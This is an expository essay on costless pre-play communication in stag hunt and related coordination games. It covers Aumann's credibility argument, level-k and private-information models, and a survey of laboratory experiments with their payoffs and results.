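Suppose lying feels as bad to Artemis as losing k points, and that Calliope hunts rabbits if Artemis says "rabbits". Artemis can expect 9r points if she says "stag" and hunts stag, 7 + r − k if she says "stag" and hunts rabbits, and 7 if she says "rabbits" and hunts rabbits. With k = 0.1, lying is her best choice whenever r is between 0.1 and about 0.86, so Calliope still has good reason to be suspicious. This range disappears only when k reaches 7/9 of a point. Artemis then says "stag" only if she means to hunt it.

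In the basic game, the same lie gains nothing, so any dislike of lying at all is enough. A hare hunter says "hare", and the listener can trust the word "stag". The difference between the two games is thus larger than it looked. A preference for honesty that only breaks ties makes the promise credible in the basic game, but it doesn't stop a hare hunter who stands to gain a point from lying. (Such a preference can do more in an evolving population, which is a separate question taken up below.)

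### Players who reason only a few steps

Aumann's listener thinks about what the speaker would want her to think. Many people don't reason that far in a game they have never played. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (2010), study players who reason through a limited number of steps. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes the partner is at level 1, and so on. Level-0 players may exist only in other players' assumptions. In the model, all players tell the truth when they would gain nothing by lying.

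Without communication, a level-1 player in Aumann's game hunts hare, the risk-dominant act. A level-2 player expects this and also hunts hare, as do players at every higher level. Players behave differently when one of them can speak before the game.

| Level | As the speaker | As the listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses at random and announces it truthfully | Chooses at random and ignores the message |
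| 1 | Says "hare" and hunts hare | Does what the speaker announced |
| 2 and above | Says "stag" and hunts stag | Does what the speaker announced |

A level-1 speaker thinks her message will be ignored, so she hunts hare and has no reason not to say so. A level-1 listener thinks speakers are level-0 players, who choose at random and report their choice truthfully, so he believes them. A level-2 speaker knows this, so she says "stag", hunts stag and gets 9. A level-2 listener expects to hear "hare", so if he hears "stag" he concludes that the speaker must be level-0. He then hunts stag too, which works out well even though his reason is mistaken.

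Aumann's liar never appears in this model, because each speaker is certain either that the listener will ignore her or that he will believe her. She would be tempted to say "stag" and hunt rabbits only if she were unsure which he would do. The model also depends on the slight preference for truth. Without it, as Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge, players act exactly as they would if they could not talk. Limited reasoning therefore complements the honesty explanation. Players at each level base their choices on what they think simpler players do, so a preference too weak to stop a liar directly can still affect everyone.

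Letting both players speak at once can raise or lower the average payoff compared with having one speaker. Two level-1 players each announce something at random and then do what the other announced, so they hunt different animals half the time and average only 6. But a level-2 player always says "stag" and hunts it, so a level-1 partner hunts stag too. If nobody is at level 0 and p is the share of level-1 players, the average payoff is 9 − 2p with one speaker and 9 − 3p² with two, so two speakers do better when p is below 2/3.

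In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström report a later experiment with eight games, each played only once. They found that models of this kind and standard equilibrium together explain many of the patterns. The behaviour of sophisticated speakers was the hardest to explain.

### When the speaker's payoffs are private

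So far Calliope has known what each outcome is worth to Artemis. If she doesn't, Aumann's argument can become a proof.

Baliga and Morris consider two firms that must each decide whether to invest in a new technology. An investment returns 100 if both firms invest and nothing if only one does. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and if the cost is 110, the first firm will not invest whatever the second does. Only the first firm knows its own cost. Each firm also gains or loses a small amount s when the other invests, whether or not it invests itself.

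If the firms can't talk, neither invests. Even if the first firm always invests when its cost is low, the second firm expects 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from investing. The value of s doesn't matter here, because a firm can't affect it by its own choice. It does matter if the first firm can announce its cost before they choose. If s is −1, a high-cost firm would rather the other did not invest, so it admits that its cost is high. A low-cost firm announces that its cost is low, and both invest. If s is +1, a high-cost firm wants the other to invest, so it also claims to have a low cost. The second firm then can't tell which cost the first firm has, and there is no equilibrium in which anyone invests.

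In general, suppose the listener has two possible acts, and every kind of speaker prefers the same one, whatever the speaker plans to do. If one message made that act more likely than another, every speaker would send it. So all the messages speakers actually send must have the same effect on the listener, and talk doesn't change what the listener does. Farrell's point about timing doesn't change this result, because a high-cost firm will not invest even after the other firm believes it.

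This proof covers only one speaker. When both players speak, their messages can convey some information, and *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) builds on this possibility. In its model, two countries each decide whether to arm. Staying unarmed corresponds to hunting stag, and arming to hunting hare. Each country knows its own cost of arming but not the other's.

Suppose each country's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If neither country arms, both get 0. A country that is alone in staying unarmed loses 12, and one that is alone in arming gains 0.1, less its cost. Countries with a cost below 0.1, which are 1% of the total, arm whatever they expect the other to do. That 1% risk of the other country arming is enough to make a country with a cost below about 0.22 arm as well. The risk is now 2.2%, which is enough to make countries with a cost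 below 0.36 arm. After 17 steps every country arms, though nearly all of them would have preferred that nobody did.

Stag hunting survived when each hunter had a small, independent chance of meeting an irresistible hare, because the hunters who didn't meet one were all alike. Here, countries' costs vary continuously, so there is always another country close enough to the threshold to be pushed into abandoning cooperation.

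Baliga and Sjöström now let both countries announce "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time. Every country wants the other to stay unarmed, so we might expect them all to say "Dove". But there is an equilibrium in which they don't. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

| Cost of arming | Share of countries | Message | After two "Doves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.53 | 15% | Dove | Arms |
| 1.53 to 2.05 | 5% | Hawk | – |
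| Above 2.05 | 80% | Dove | Stays unarmed |

After two "Hawks" neither country arms, and after one "Hawk" and one "Dove" both do. Countries in the middle group say "Hawk" because they then know exactly what the other will do and can match it. Their absence leaves a gap in the range of arming costs among the countries that say "Dove", and the chain of suspicion stops there. The countries with low arming costs that say "Dove" and arm anyway are insincere, and Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an example.

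Solving their equations for these numbers, I find that both countries stay unarmed 63% of the time, instead of never. If the gain from arming alone falls to 0.01, the figure rises to 85%, and at 0.001 to 95%. Talk can achieve a great deal even though every speaker wants the same thing from the listener. But the incentives that keep the groups apart are weak. In the first case, a country with a cost of 1.8 expects to lose 1.71 by saying "Hawk" and 1.72 by saying "Dove" and arming. The countries must also have somehow learned that two "Hawk" announcements mean peace.

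It is still an equilibrium for both players to ignore all messages and arm. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) defines a condition that can exclude such outcomes, called communication-proofness. An equilibrium meets this condition if, after the players have talked, talking again would not let them move to another equilibrium that is better for both.

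### Watching the partner prepare

Artemis might do better to look at what Calliope is carrying. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, models hunters who first prepare either stag-hunting gear or rabbit nets and then inspect each other from a distance. Each receives a signal of what the other has prepared that is correct with a probability between 1/2 and 1. If both are content, each hunts as prepared. Otherwise they start again, and the delay makes every later payoff worth slightly less.

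This alone does not remove the bad equilibrium. If everyone always prepares for rabbits and goes ahead, a hunter who prepares for stag waits in vain. Kuhle therefore adds a small chance that a hunter prepares for stag by mistake. Suppose that in Aumann's game this happens one time in a hundred and the signs are perfectly reliable. Artemis can prepare for stag every time and start only when she sees that Calliope has too. She waits about a hundred rounds on average and then gets 9, instead of about 7 at once. Waiting is worthwhile if each round of delay reduces the payoff by less than about 0.3%.

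Calliope can reason in the same way. Kuhle proves that, for any fixed chance of such mistakes, the probability of ending in all-stag approaches 1 in every equilibrium as the signs become precise and the delays cheap. This holds even when hare is risk-dominant. The approach can be slow, though. With a 1% chance of mistakes in Aumann's game, Kuhle's formula guarantees all-stag at least 82% of the time if one sign in 10,000 is wrong and each delay costs one ten-thousandth of the payoff. If both figures are one in a thousand, it guarantees nothing. (The true probability may be higher than the guarantee.)

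These signs differ from costless talk because hunters in Kuhle's model can only carry out what they have prepared. A rabbit hunter can say "stag" and still hunt rabbits, but to look reliably like a stag hunter, Calliope has to bring the gear for hunting stag, and if the hunt goes ahead, she hunts stag. She can change her gear after any delay, so preparation isn't a binding promise, but changing it takes time and both hunters lose by waiting.

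Artemis can also stop the hunt if she dislikes what she sees, which talk alone wouldn't let her do. If Calliope could force the hunt to start at no cost, she could turn up with rabbit nets, see Artemis equipped for stag and start anyway, getting 8 while Artemis got nothing. Kuhle shows that all the equilibria of the original game then return, however precise the signs are. The result favouring stag is restored if forcing the start costs more than the most a hare hunter could gain from the hunt, which is 8 in Aumann's game.

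## Does talk help people coordinate in the laboratory?

Whether a costless promise works depends on what players expect of one another, and experimenters can test this by watching people play for money. In the usual design, described in Crawford's survey, anonymous strangers play the same game many times with changing partners and communicate only by computer or written notes. To judge what talk adds, we first need to know how people play without it.

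### Groups without messages

The best-known evidence of failure to coordinate comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), in which groups of 14 to 16 people played a kind of stag hunt with seven acts instead of two. Each person chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times his or her own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 when the lowest number was 1 earned only 10 cents. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is.

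The groups quickly fell to 1, the worst of the seven equilibria, and stayed there. Van Huyck and colleagues then removed the penalty for choosing a number above the lowest, and play soon moved to 7. In four of six sessions, the penalty returned for five more rounds after this success, and play collapsed again. *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments by Devetag and Ortmann, lists several later teams that saw the same collapse, some with groups as small as six.

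A short calculation shows why large groups find this hard. Suppose people choose only between 7 and 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else chooses 7. With a single partner, that partner must be at least 50% likely to choose 7, but in a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be about 95% likely to do so.

Van Huyck and colleagues found that pairs who stayed together reached 7, but people who changed partners every round did not. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a small group is not enough. It also matters whether people can build up trust with a particular partner.

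### Pairs without messages

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled the choices of 970 people from eight experiments on two-player stag hunts. Nobody could send messages, and nobody kept the same partner throughout. Their figures for games in which a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does are:

| Stag threshold | Hunted stag in round 1 | Hunted stag in round 8 |
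|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.69 | 73% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 13% |

On average, people hunt stag less when they need more confidence that their partner will too, and this difference grows with experience. But groups of strangers facing the same payoffs can end up behaving very differently. In the eight sessions with the basic game's payoff structure (threshold 0.75), the share hunting stag in round 8 ranged from 0% to 100%.

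Features of the payoffs other than the threshold also matter. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three games with the same threshold, 0.8, but different costs for a wrong choice. The percentages below again come from the pooled data, and those for the last game include data from a later experiment with the same payoff structure.

| Payoffs a, b, c, d | Advantage of hare against a 50–50 partner | Hunted stag in round 1 | Hunted stag in round 8 |
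|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 0, 35, 40 | 15 | 53% | 31% |
| 45, 0, 40, 20 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 45, 0, 42, 12 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% |

(In the game with the largest advantage, c is below d, so a hare hunter does slightly worse when the partner hunts stag. Experimenters often count such games as stag hunts too.) All-hare is risk-dominant and all-stag is payoff-dominant in every game, so neither criterion can explain the difference. People seem to abandon stag more slowly when they lose little by hunting it.

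Repeating exactly the same game may also make coordination failure look more inevitable than it is. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) changed the value of a hare every round, drawing it at random between zero and the value of a shared stag. They also shuffled the labels of the two acts, so that players couldn't just repeat "the left one". Groups of eight played 75 rounds. When a hare was worth more than half a shared stag, which makes hare risk-dominant, players still chose stag 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten. By the global-game argument, they should always have chosen hare in these rounds. Devetag and Ortmann suggest that this happened partly because players knew from the instructions that they would stay with the same seven people for all 75 rounds, so each could expect to meet every other about ten times.

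In an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, 70 people played sixteen stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, and never met the same partner twice. A shared stag was always worth 90 and a shared hare 60, while the other two payoffs varied. In the last round, 9% hunted stag in the game with the highest threshold (0.91) and 97% in the game with the lowest (0.24). In one game, only 40% hunted stag even though it was narrowly risk-dominant. Paying people in lottery tickets instead of money, to remove the effect of their attitudes to risk, made almost no difference.

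When other people played just one of these games in each round, many more of them hunted stag. In a game with a threshold of 0.62, the share hunting stag fell from 47% to 20% among those playing sixteen games at once, but rose to a high level among those playing only that game. To test whether sixteen games were too much to think about, Dal Bó and colleagues made a single game harder by adding three more acts, but people played it much like the simple version. Whatever the explanation, a stag hunt's payoffs don't determine how people will play it, even in a laboratory.

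How partners are matched also causes results to differ between experiments. Devetag and Ortmann report that Clark and Sefton (2001) had some people play a stag hunt repeatedly with one partner and others with a new partner each time. In the first round, before players had any experience of one another, 60% of those in fixed pairs hunted stag, compared with 30% of those in changing pairs. With a fixed partner, it can be worthwhile to hunt stag alone once or twice as a costly signal of willingness to cooperate.

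Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule". Their survey supports the claim that experimenters have found many ways to prevent it, such as smaller groups, fixed partners, smaller losses from mistakes, and messages, but it is weaker evidence that failure is rare without such measures. At a threshold of 0.8, with changing partners and a hare worth the same in every case, only 13% of people were still hunting stag after eight rounds.

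### One speaker or two

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) added messages to a game of this kind. Players earned 1,000 points each if both hunted stag. A player who hunted stag alone earned 0, and one who hunted hare earned 800 whatever the partner did. Each player met every other player in the session twice. More points gave a player a better chance of winning a money prize, which should make players' attitudes to risk irrelevant.

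Cooper and colleagues found that pairs who could not send messages persistently failed to reach all-stag. When one player in each pair could announce an intended act, more pairs reached all-stag, but failures remained common. When both players announced at the same time, play settled on all-stag.

A second announcement may help so much because it reassures both players. As in the basic game, a hare hunter gains nothing by lying, but when only one player speaks, even an honest speaker may be nervous. Someone who says "stag" needs to be 80% sure that the listener will hunt stag too, and hears nothing in reply. The listener may realise this and wonder whether the speaker will hunt hare after all. If both say "stag", each has heard that the other intends to hunt stag.

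*Alternative institutions for resolving coordination problems* (1994), a follow-up chapter on these experiments, compares the stag hunt with the battle of the sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different event. One of them has to give way. Letting only one person speak settles who it will be, whereas two speakers may contradict each other. Stag hunters already want the same outcome but lack confidence that the other will hunt stag, and in the experiments only two-way talk gave them enough confidence.

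The model of players who reason only a few steps also predicts that two speakers do better than one, but for a different reason. If p is the share of level-1 players and nobody is at level 0, Ellingsen and Östling's assumptions imply that a fraction 1 − p of pairs reach all-stag with one speaker and 1 − ¾p² with two. Two speakers do better whenever p is above zero. If half the players are at level 1, for example, 50% of pairs reach all-stag with one speaker and 81% with two.

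Yet the ranking has not held in every experiment. When Cooper and colleagues added a third act, "cooperate", which could benefit both players but was never a player's own best choice, one-way talk raised the frequency of the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failures. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024), a replication, found the reverse ranking in an ordinary stag hunt. In that study, 136 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, played 15 rounds with changing partners. In the last five rounds, both players chose stag 20% of the time without messages, 90% with one speaker and 51% with two.

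In Agranov's data, pairs with two-way communication hunted stag less often because the two players often didn't both propose it. With one speaker, 92% of messages proposed stag, and both players then nearly always did what the message proposed. With two speakers, players hunted stag only if both messages proposed it, which happened in just 62% of pairs. Part of this drop arose because two people had to propose stag instead of one. If each had done so 92% of the time, independently of the other, only 85% of pairs would have agreed on it. The rest of the drop, from 85% to 62%, means that people were less willing to propose stag when the other person was speaking too.

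So a second message can reassure, but it also gives the pair another chance to fail. Which effect is larger depends on how often people say "hare", which may vary between groups. Agranov had only about 20 people in each condition, and they met one another repeatedly, so a few discouraging early rounds could have affected everyone in the two-way condition. Her result shows that two-way talk doesn't guarantee all-stag, but it isn't enough to show that one-way talk is generally better. Her figures for one-way talk are close to those from an earlier experiment by Gary Charness.

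Agranov also tried a version in which all-stag had the same total value but only one of the two players gained by moving to it from all-hare. This is no longer a stag hunt in the strict sense, and talk helped much less. Pairs reached all-stag 2% of the time without messages, 27% with one speaker and 28% with two. Players mostly did what the messages proposed, but fewer than half of the lone speakers proposed all-stag. Surprisingly, the players who stood to gain from it proposed it less often than those who did not (38% against 48%).

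### Words compared with past behaviour

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared promises with past actions as ways to learn what a partner will do. Their stag hunt had payoffs of 70, 10, 55 and 55, which give it the same threshold as the basic game, 0.75. Each session had twenty people, and nobody met the same partner twice in ten rounds of a game. From the second round on, a randomly chosen member of each pair sent a message in one condition. In another, one member saw the other's choice in the previous round, made against somebody else.

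Based on the reported totals, pairs reached all-stag 36% of the time over the ten rounds with no information, 59% when one player saw the other's last act, and 76% when one player sent a message. Stag hunting declined over time without information and increased with messages. The next table shows what players learned, what they could reasonably expect as a result, and what they did.

| What the player learned about the partner | Partner then hunted stag | Player hunted stag |
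|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Said "stag" | 92% | 98% |
| Said "hare" | 28% | 13% |
| Hunted stag last round | 87% | 83% |
| Hunted hare last round | 41% | 56% |

With no information about the partner, the average chance that they would hunt stag was below the 75% threshold. It was well above the threshold when the partner had said "stag" or had recently hunted stag, so people were right to respond to either. Messages worked better partly because people followed them more closely. Over half of those who saw that their partner had just hunted hare still chose stag, which earned them 35 points on average when hare would have earned them 55. They may have hoped that the partner had only been unlucky in the previous match. Unlike a message about the coming hunt, a past act may have been a response to someone else.

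Duffy and Feltovich ran only three sessions per condition. Coordination and payoffs were significantly higher with messages than without information, but the difference between messages and past acts could be due to chance. Which kind of information helps more also depends on the game. In their prisoner's dilemma, where a sender has a clear reason to lie, a player's last act was a better guide than the player's message. Devetag and Ortmann summarise later work in which Duffy and Feltovich combined the two kinds of information in the stag hunt, and the risk of being caught in a lie raised coordination further.

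### Nine speakers at once

Players in large groups need much more confidence in one another than players in pairs, and more speakers might spoil an agreement. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested whether talk could still help large groups. They used Van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs and had groups of nine play eight rounds. In some sessions, everyone first sent a number from 1 to 7 to indicate their planned choice, and a screen showed how many people had sent each number. After each round, players learned the lowest number chosen but not who had chosen it.

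All four groups without messages failed. Of the eight groups with messages, six ended with a majority choosing 7. In one of these, everybody chose 7 in every round and earned $10.40, the most the game allowed. Average earnings in the groups without messages were between $4.23 and $4.90.

About 80% of people chose 7 in the first round, whether or not they could send messages. At that rate, a person who chooses 7 has only about a 17% chance that all eight others do the same, so nearly every group can expect someone to choose a lower number early on. In three of the four groups without messages, someone chose 1 in the first round and the others soon gave up on 7. Groups with messages had a way to recover, because people who had just lost money could see how many of the others still meant to choose 7.

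Half of the players changed their message at least once. More than 30% did so between the first round and the second, but only about 15% did between the last two rounds. Blume and Ortmann think the players may have been negotiating, with some pressing for the best outcome and others for a safer one. They also see a resemblance to evolutionary models in which players drop a combination of signals that has failed and try a new one. Their data can't separate these explanations, because Blume and Ortmann recorded what each player said and did but not how the player would have responded to other messages.

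In the two groups that failed despite talking, more than 30% of players kept changing their messages almost to the end. Many announced 7 and then chose something lower, so the announcements lost their value. Others announced 1 and chose 1, although they would have lost nothing by encouraging the rest to aim higher. Blume and Ortmann suggest that these players did not want to hurt others with a false message. One of the failed groups averaged $3.90, less than any group that could not talk. Talk can leave a group worse off than silence if some players believe promises that others break.

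Messages also helped in a game where pay depended on the middle number chosen instead of the lowest, so one cautious person couldn't ruin the result. But people started lower in this game, with only 29% choosing 7 in the first round without messages. Messages raised this to 54%, and seven of eight groups ended with a majority choosing 7, compared with two of eight without messages.

### A shared language and small stakes

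In all these experiments with messages, people chose from a short list in which each message named an act or a number, so they knew what the messages meant before they started. We can therefore learn from the results how people use a language they already have, but not how a signal without a meaning might acquire one.

Most of the experiments also told people the payoffs. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, Hallers-Haalboom, De Jaegher and colleagues (2025) had students work out the payoffs of a stag hunt by playing it repeatedly, and varied whether they could communicate. Students who could communicate cooperated more. Learning the payoffs through play is closer to many situations outside the laboratory, but it means players can tell each other what they have discovered about the game as well as what they intend to do. More cooperation therefore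 need not mean that they trusted each other's promises more.

The amounts of money were small. In Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt, each point was a 1% chance of winning a dollar, so a shared stag was worth 15 cents more than a hare, and hunting stag alone cost 45 cents. Agranov paid a bonus to only one participant in five. People who will risk 45 cents on a stranger's word might not accept the bet described earlier, in which a partner's refusal costs $90,000. Running the same laboratory game with more money would not fully settle this, because people with a lot to lose usually want to know who their partner is, and experimenters deliberately withhold that.

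## Do people trust a message that even a hare hunter would send?

In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues and by Duffy and Feltovich, a hare was worth the same whatever the partner did, so a hare hunter had no reason to lie. To test Aumann's argument, experimenters have to give hare hunters something to gain from a false promise.

### Choosing before or after speaking

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each round, one member of each pair marked a form to say which act they intended to play. For comparison, some students played without messages. Charness used three sets of payoffs, the third being those of Aumann's game multiplied by ten.

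| Payoffs a, b, c, d | Stag threshold | Both hunted stag, no messages | Both hunted stag, one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 50, 80, 70 | 0.67 | 21% | 84% |
| 90, 10, 80, 70 | 0.86 | 13% | 88% |
| 90, 0, 80, 70 | 0.875 | 17% | 86% |

The 66 people who played with messages said "stag" 95% of the time when it was their turn to speak. After that message, 94% of senders and 94% of listeners hunted stag. Listeners were right to trust it, since the senders' 94% is above all three thresholds. The results were almost the same whether a lone stag hunter got 50 points or nothing.

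To check whether the students simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness had 18 others play a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of form. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time and broke the promise nine times out of ten. Breaking a promise that the partner believed raised the sender's payoff from 90 to 120 in that game, but lowered it from 90 to 80 in the stag hunts. The students therefore distinguished self-committing promises from other promises, as Farrell thought they would.

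Farrell had also conceded that Aumann was right about senders who choose their act before they speak. Charness tested this with 36 more people and the second set of payoffs, having senders record their decision before their message. Both players now hunted stag only 38% of the time. When a sender said "stag", it was true 57% of the time, and 56% of listeners hunted stag in response. A listener needed to be 86% sure that the sender would hunt stag for stag to be the better choice.

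Groups varied widely around these averages. Charness rematched people only within groups of six, without telling them. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. When Charness treated each group as a single observation, the order of message and act had a barely significant effect. By the same test, results with the act first did not differ significantly from those with no messages.

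It is odd that the order of message and choice matters, since the payoffs are the same and the listener never sees the sender's act before choosing. Zultan (2013), in *Timing of messages and the Aumann conjecture*, notes that standard game theory ignores the timing and so cannot explain its effect; Zultan's own model treats the sender as more than one self. Charness suggests that choosing first draws attention to the sender's self-interest. A listener who knows that the sender has already chosen may ask, like Aumann, what a hare hunter would write. If the sender has yet to choose, the listener more naturally asks, like Farrell, what the sender will do once believed. Listeners who always asked both questions would ignore the order, and Charness thinks that sophisticated players might behave the same way in both cases.

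Listeners' reasoning is only part of the explanation, because senders also behaved differently. They hunted hare 9% of the time when they spoke before choosing and 53% when they chose before speaking, perhaps because they expected listeners to doubt them. The wording also differed. Senders who spoke first wrote "I intend to play", which sounds like a promise, while those who chose first wrote "I indicate that my play is", which is a report. Some of the distrust came from experience, as the share of pairs reaching all-stag fell from 55% to below 40% over the rounds in which senders chose first.

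### Agreements that players broke

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had already got a much less encouraging result in Manchester. They compared two games. In one, a hare hunter gained nothing when the partner hunted stag, and in the other he gained 200 points. For each game, 40 students played with messages and 40 without, 160 in all, and nobody met the same partner twice in ten rounds. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions at the same time, by computer. The average payoffs below are calculated from the outcomes the paper reports.

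| | Hare hunter gains nothing | Hare hunter gains 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs a, b, c, d | 1000, 0, 800, 800 | 1000, 0, 900, 700 |
| "Stag" messages | 86% | 81% |
| Stag play after both said "stag" | 96% | 50% |
| Both hunted stag, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunted stag, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Average payoff, no messages | 684 | 649 |
| Average payoff, with messages | 886 | 638 |

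People said "stag" about equally often in the two games, but they usually kept their agreements only in the first. Of the pairs in which both players said "stag", 137 of 148 hunted it in the first game and 32 of 130 in the second. Clark and colleagues conclude that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers the partner to hunt stag.

In the second game, talk even lowered average earnings slightly. It led more people to hunt stag, but the share of pairs in which one hunted stag and the other hare also rose, from 27% to 47%. Given how the others behaved, the most profitable strategy was to say "stag" and hunt hare.

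The second game also has a slightly higher stag threshold, 0.875 instead of 0.8. This difference probably explains little, since people played the two games similarly when they couldn't talk.

Players can trust each other's messages and still use them to agree on hare, the worse equilibrium. Clark and colleagues tested a game in which a hare hunter would rather the partner hunted hare too, and so had no reason to promise stag falsely. A shared stag was worth 1000 points, a shared hare 900, hunting hare while the partner hunted stag 700, and hunting stag alone 0. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half of the messages were "stag", and many pairs agreed on hare. Clark and colleagues calculate that, given how people responded to messages, saying "hare" earned more than saying "stag" unless a shared hare was worth less than about 850 points.

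### Same payoffs, different results

Charness later gave the second Manchester game to 24 students in Barcelona, with one written message per pair. All 120 messages were "stag", and both players then hunted stag 101 times (84%). The Manchester figure was 18.5%. Both experiments used the same payoffs, so payoffs can't explain the difference.

The most obvious remaining difference is the number of speakers. A lone speaker has to wonder whether the listener believes her, and the listener has to wonder whether she means it. When both speak, each has both worries. *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments* (Burton, Loomes and Sefton, 2005) reports another experiment in which one-way talk did better than two-way talk, which gives this explanation some independent support. But having two speakers helped in Cooper and colleagues' game, where nobody gained by lying. A second message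 may be more reassuring when its sender has no reason to deceive.

The students may also have differed. Without messages, those in Barcelona hunted stag 29% of the time at a threshold of 0.875, compared with 19% in Manchester. Charness rematched people within groups of six, so each person met the same five partners about twice, and one person's good or bad experience could soon affect the whole group.

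Repetition can also destroy initial trust. Burton and colleagues found that most players said "stag" and hunted it if their partner said the same, but a significant minority lied about what they would do. In some of the sessions with such players, people ended up saying "stag" and hunting hare. Two experiments with the same rules could therefore end very differently if one had a few more liars in the early rounds.

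Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, had 160 students in Birmingham play a version of Baliga and Sjöström's arms race only once, with each player knowing only their own type. Refraining from building weapons corresponds to hunting stag. One player in ten was an aggressive type, who earned more by building whatever the partner did. Four in ten were fairly aggressive and needed to be 98% sure that the partner would refrain before they could expect to earn more by refraining themselves. The rest needed to be only 33% or 50% sure, depending on the version of the game. Players of every type earned more if the partner refrained (£2.50 more if they built weapons themselves and £5.50 more if they did not), so all had a reason to promise to refrain.

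Without messages, 55% of players built weapons in one version and 65% in the other. When players could first write to each other in their own words, 3 out of 40 built weapons in each version.

The payoffs can't justify this much cooperation. About 92% of players refrained, but at that rate the fairly aggressive ones would have earned slightly more by building. Each version had four aggressive players, so at least one of them must have refrained even though building would have earned them more. Talk must have changed more than players' beliefs about their partners. Players who have exchanged messages in their own words may feel obliged to each other, or start to care what the other earns. Khan's experiment is therefore good evidence that a free-form conversation can prevent conflict between strangers, but it doesn't show that they reasoned their way past Aumann's objection.

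### Messages with a small fee

Charging players to send a message might help if they distrust "stag" because a hare hunter can send it for free. In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) let both players in a stag hunt send a message or stay silent, and varied the fee for sending one. Their game had payoffs of 1000, 0, 800 and 800, so it did not directly test Aumann's argument. The 250 participants in Pittsburgh played 40 rounds with randomly chosen partners.

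| Fee for a message | Sent "stag" | Hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| Messages not available | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

Even a fee of 10 points, less than half a cent, put most people off sending messages, but they still hunted stag almost as often as when messages were free. With fees of 10 and 100 points, people hunted stag more than 70% of the time even when neither player had sent a message.

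Blume and colleagues explain this by forward induction, which means predicting a player's next move by assuming he had a good reason for his last one. Suppose the fee is 100, and Ann and Bob both expect to stay silent and hunt hare, for 800 each. If Bob unexpectedly pays to send a message, he must hope to end up with more than 800. Hunting hare would now leave him with 700, while hunting stag could leave him with 900, so he must be planning to hunt stag. Ann sees this and hunts stag too. Paying is therefore worthwhile for Bob, so the expectation that both will stay silent and hunt hare is not stable.

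Suppose they both expect to pay and hunt stag, for 900 each. If Bob unexpectedly does not pay, he must hope for at least 900, which he can get only by hunting stag. So Ann again hunts stag, and Bob saves the fee. In the only equilibrium without randomising that survives both steps, nobody pays and both hunt stag.

The argument fails if the fee is zero, since a hare hunter could then send a message without losing anything. It also fails if the fee is 300, because a shared stag is worth only 200 more than a hare and nobody has a good reason to pay. This fits the fall in stag hunting at the highest fee, which also shows that being able to send messages isn't enough by itself. With the two smaller fees, stag hunting was more common from the first round, so people did not have to learn it by paying for messages first.

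I doubt that many participants went through these steps. They may simply have felt no need to speak when either of them could have. Blume and colleagues compare this to coworkers who hold a weekly meeting without confirming it every time, because anyone who foresees a problem can send a message. But silence was not completely reassuring. With a fee of 10, people who hunted stag after neither player had spoken earned 809 on average, hardly more than the 800 they could have had for certain.

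In Aumann's game, a very small fee would not make the promise credible. A hare hunter who thinks there is a 7/8 chance that his partner will believe him expects 7.875 points instead of 7, so he would pay half a point to say "stag". (If he were any surer, he would do better to hunt stag himself.) Unless the fee is more than 7/8 of a point, a message doesn't show that the sender means to hunt stag. But if the fee is more than 9/8, the second step fails, because a player who was expecting 9 minus the fee might now stay silent and hunt hare in the hope of getting 7.875. Forward induction therefore leads to silent stag hunting only if the fee is close to one point.

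### What hare hunters say

Aumann argued that hare hunters will say "stag" if they gain by it, and that listeners will therefore ignore the word. We can check the first claim against Charness's results by looking only at senders who hunted hare. His results include a rerun of Cooper and colleagues' game, in which a hare hunter gains nothing by lying.

| Game played in Barcelona | Senders who hunted hare | Of these, said "stag" | "Stag" messages that were true |
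|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues' game | 23 of 120 | 13% | 97% |
| Charness's games, message first | 30 of 330 | 63% | 94% |
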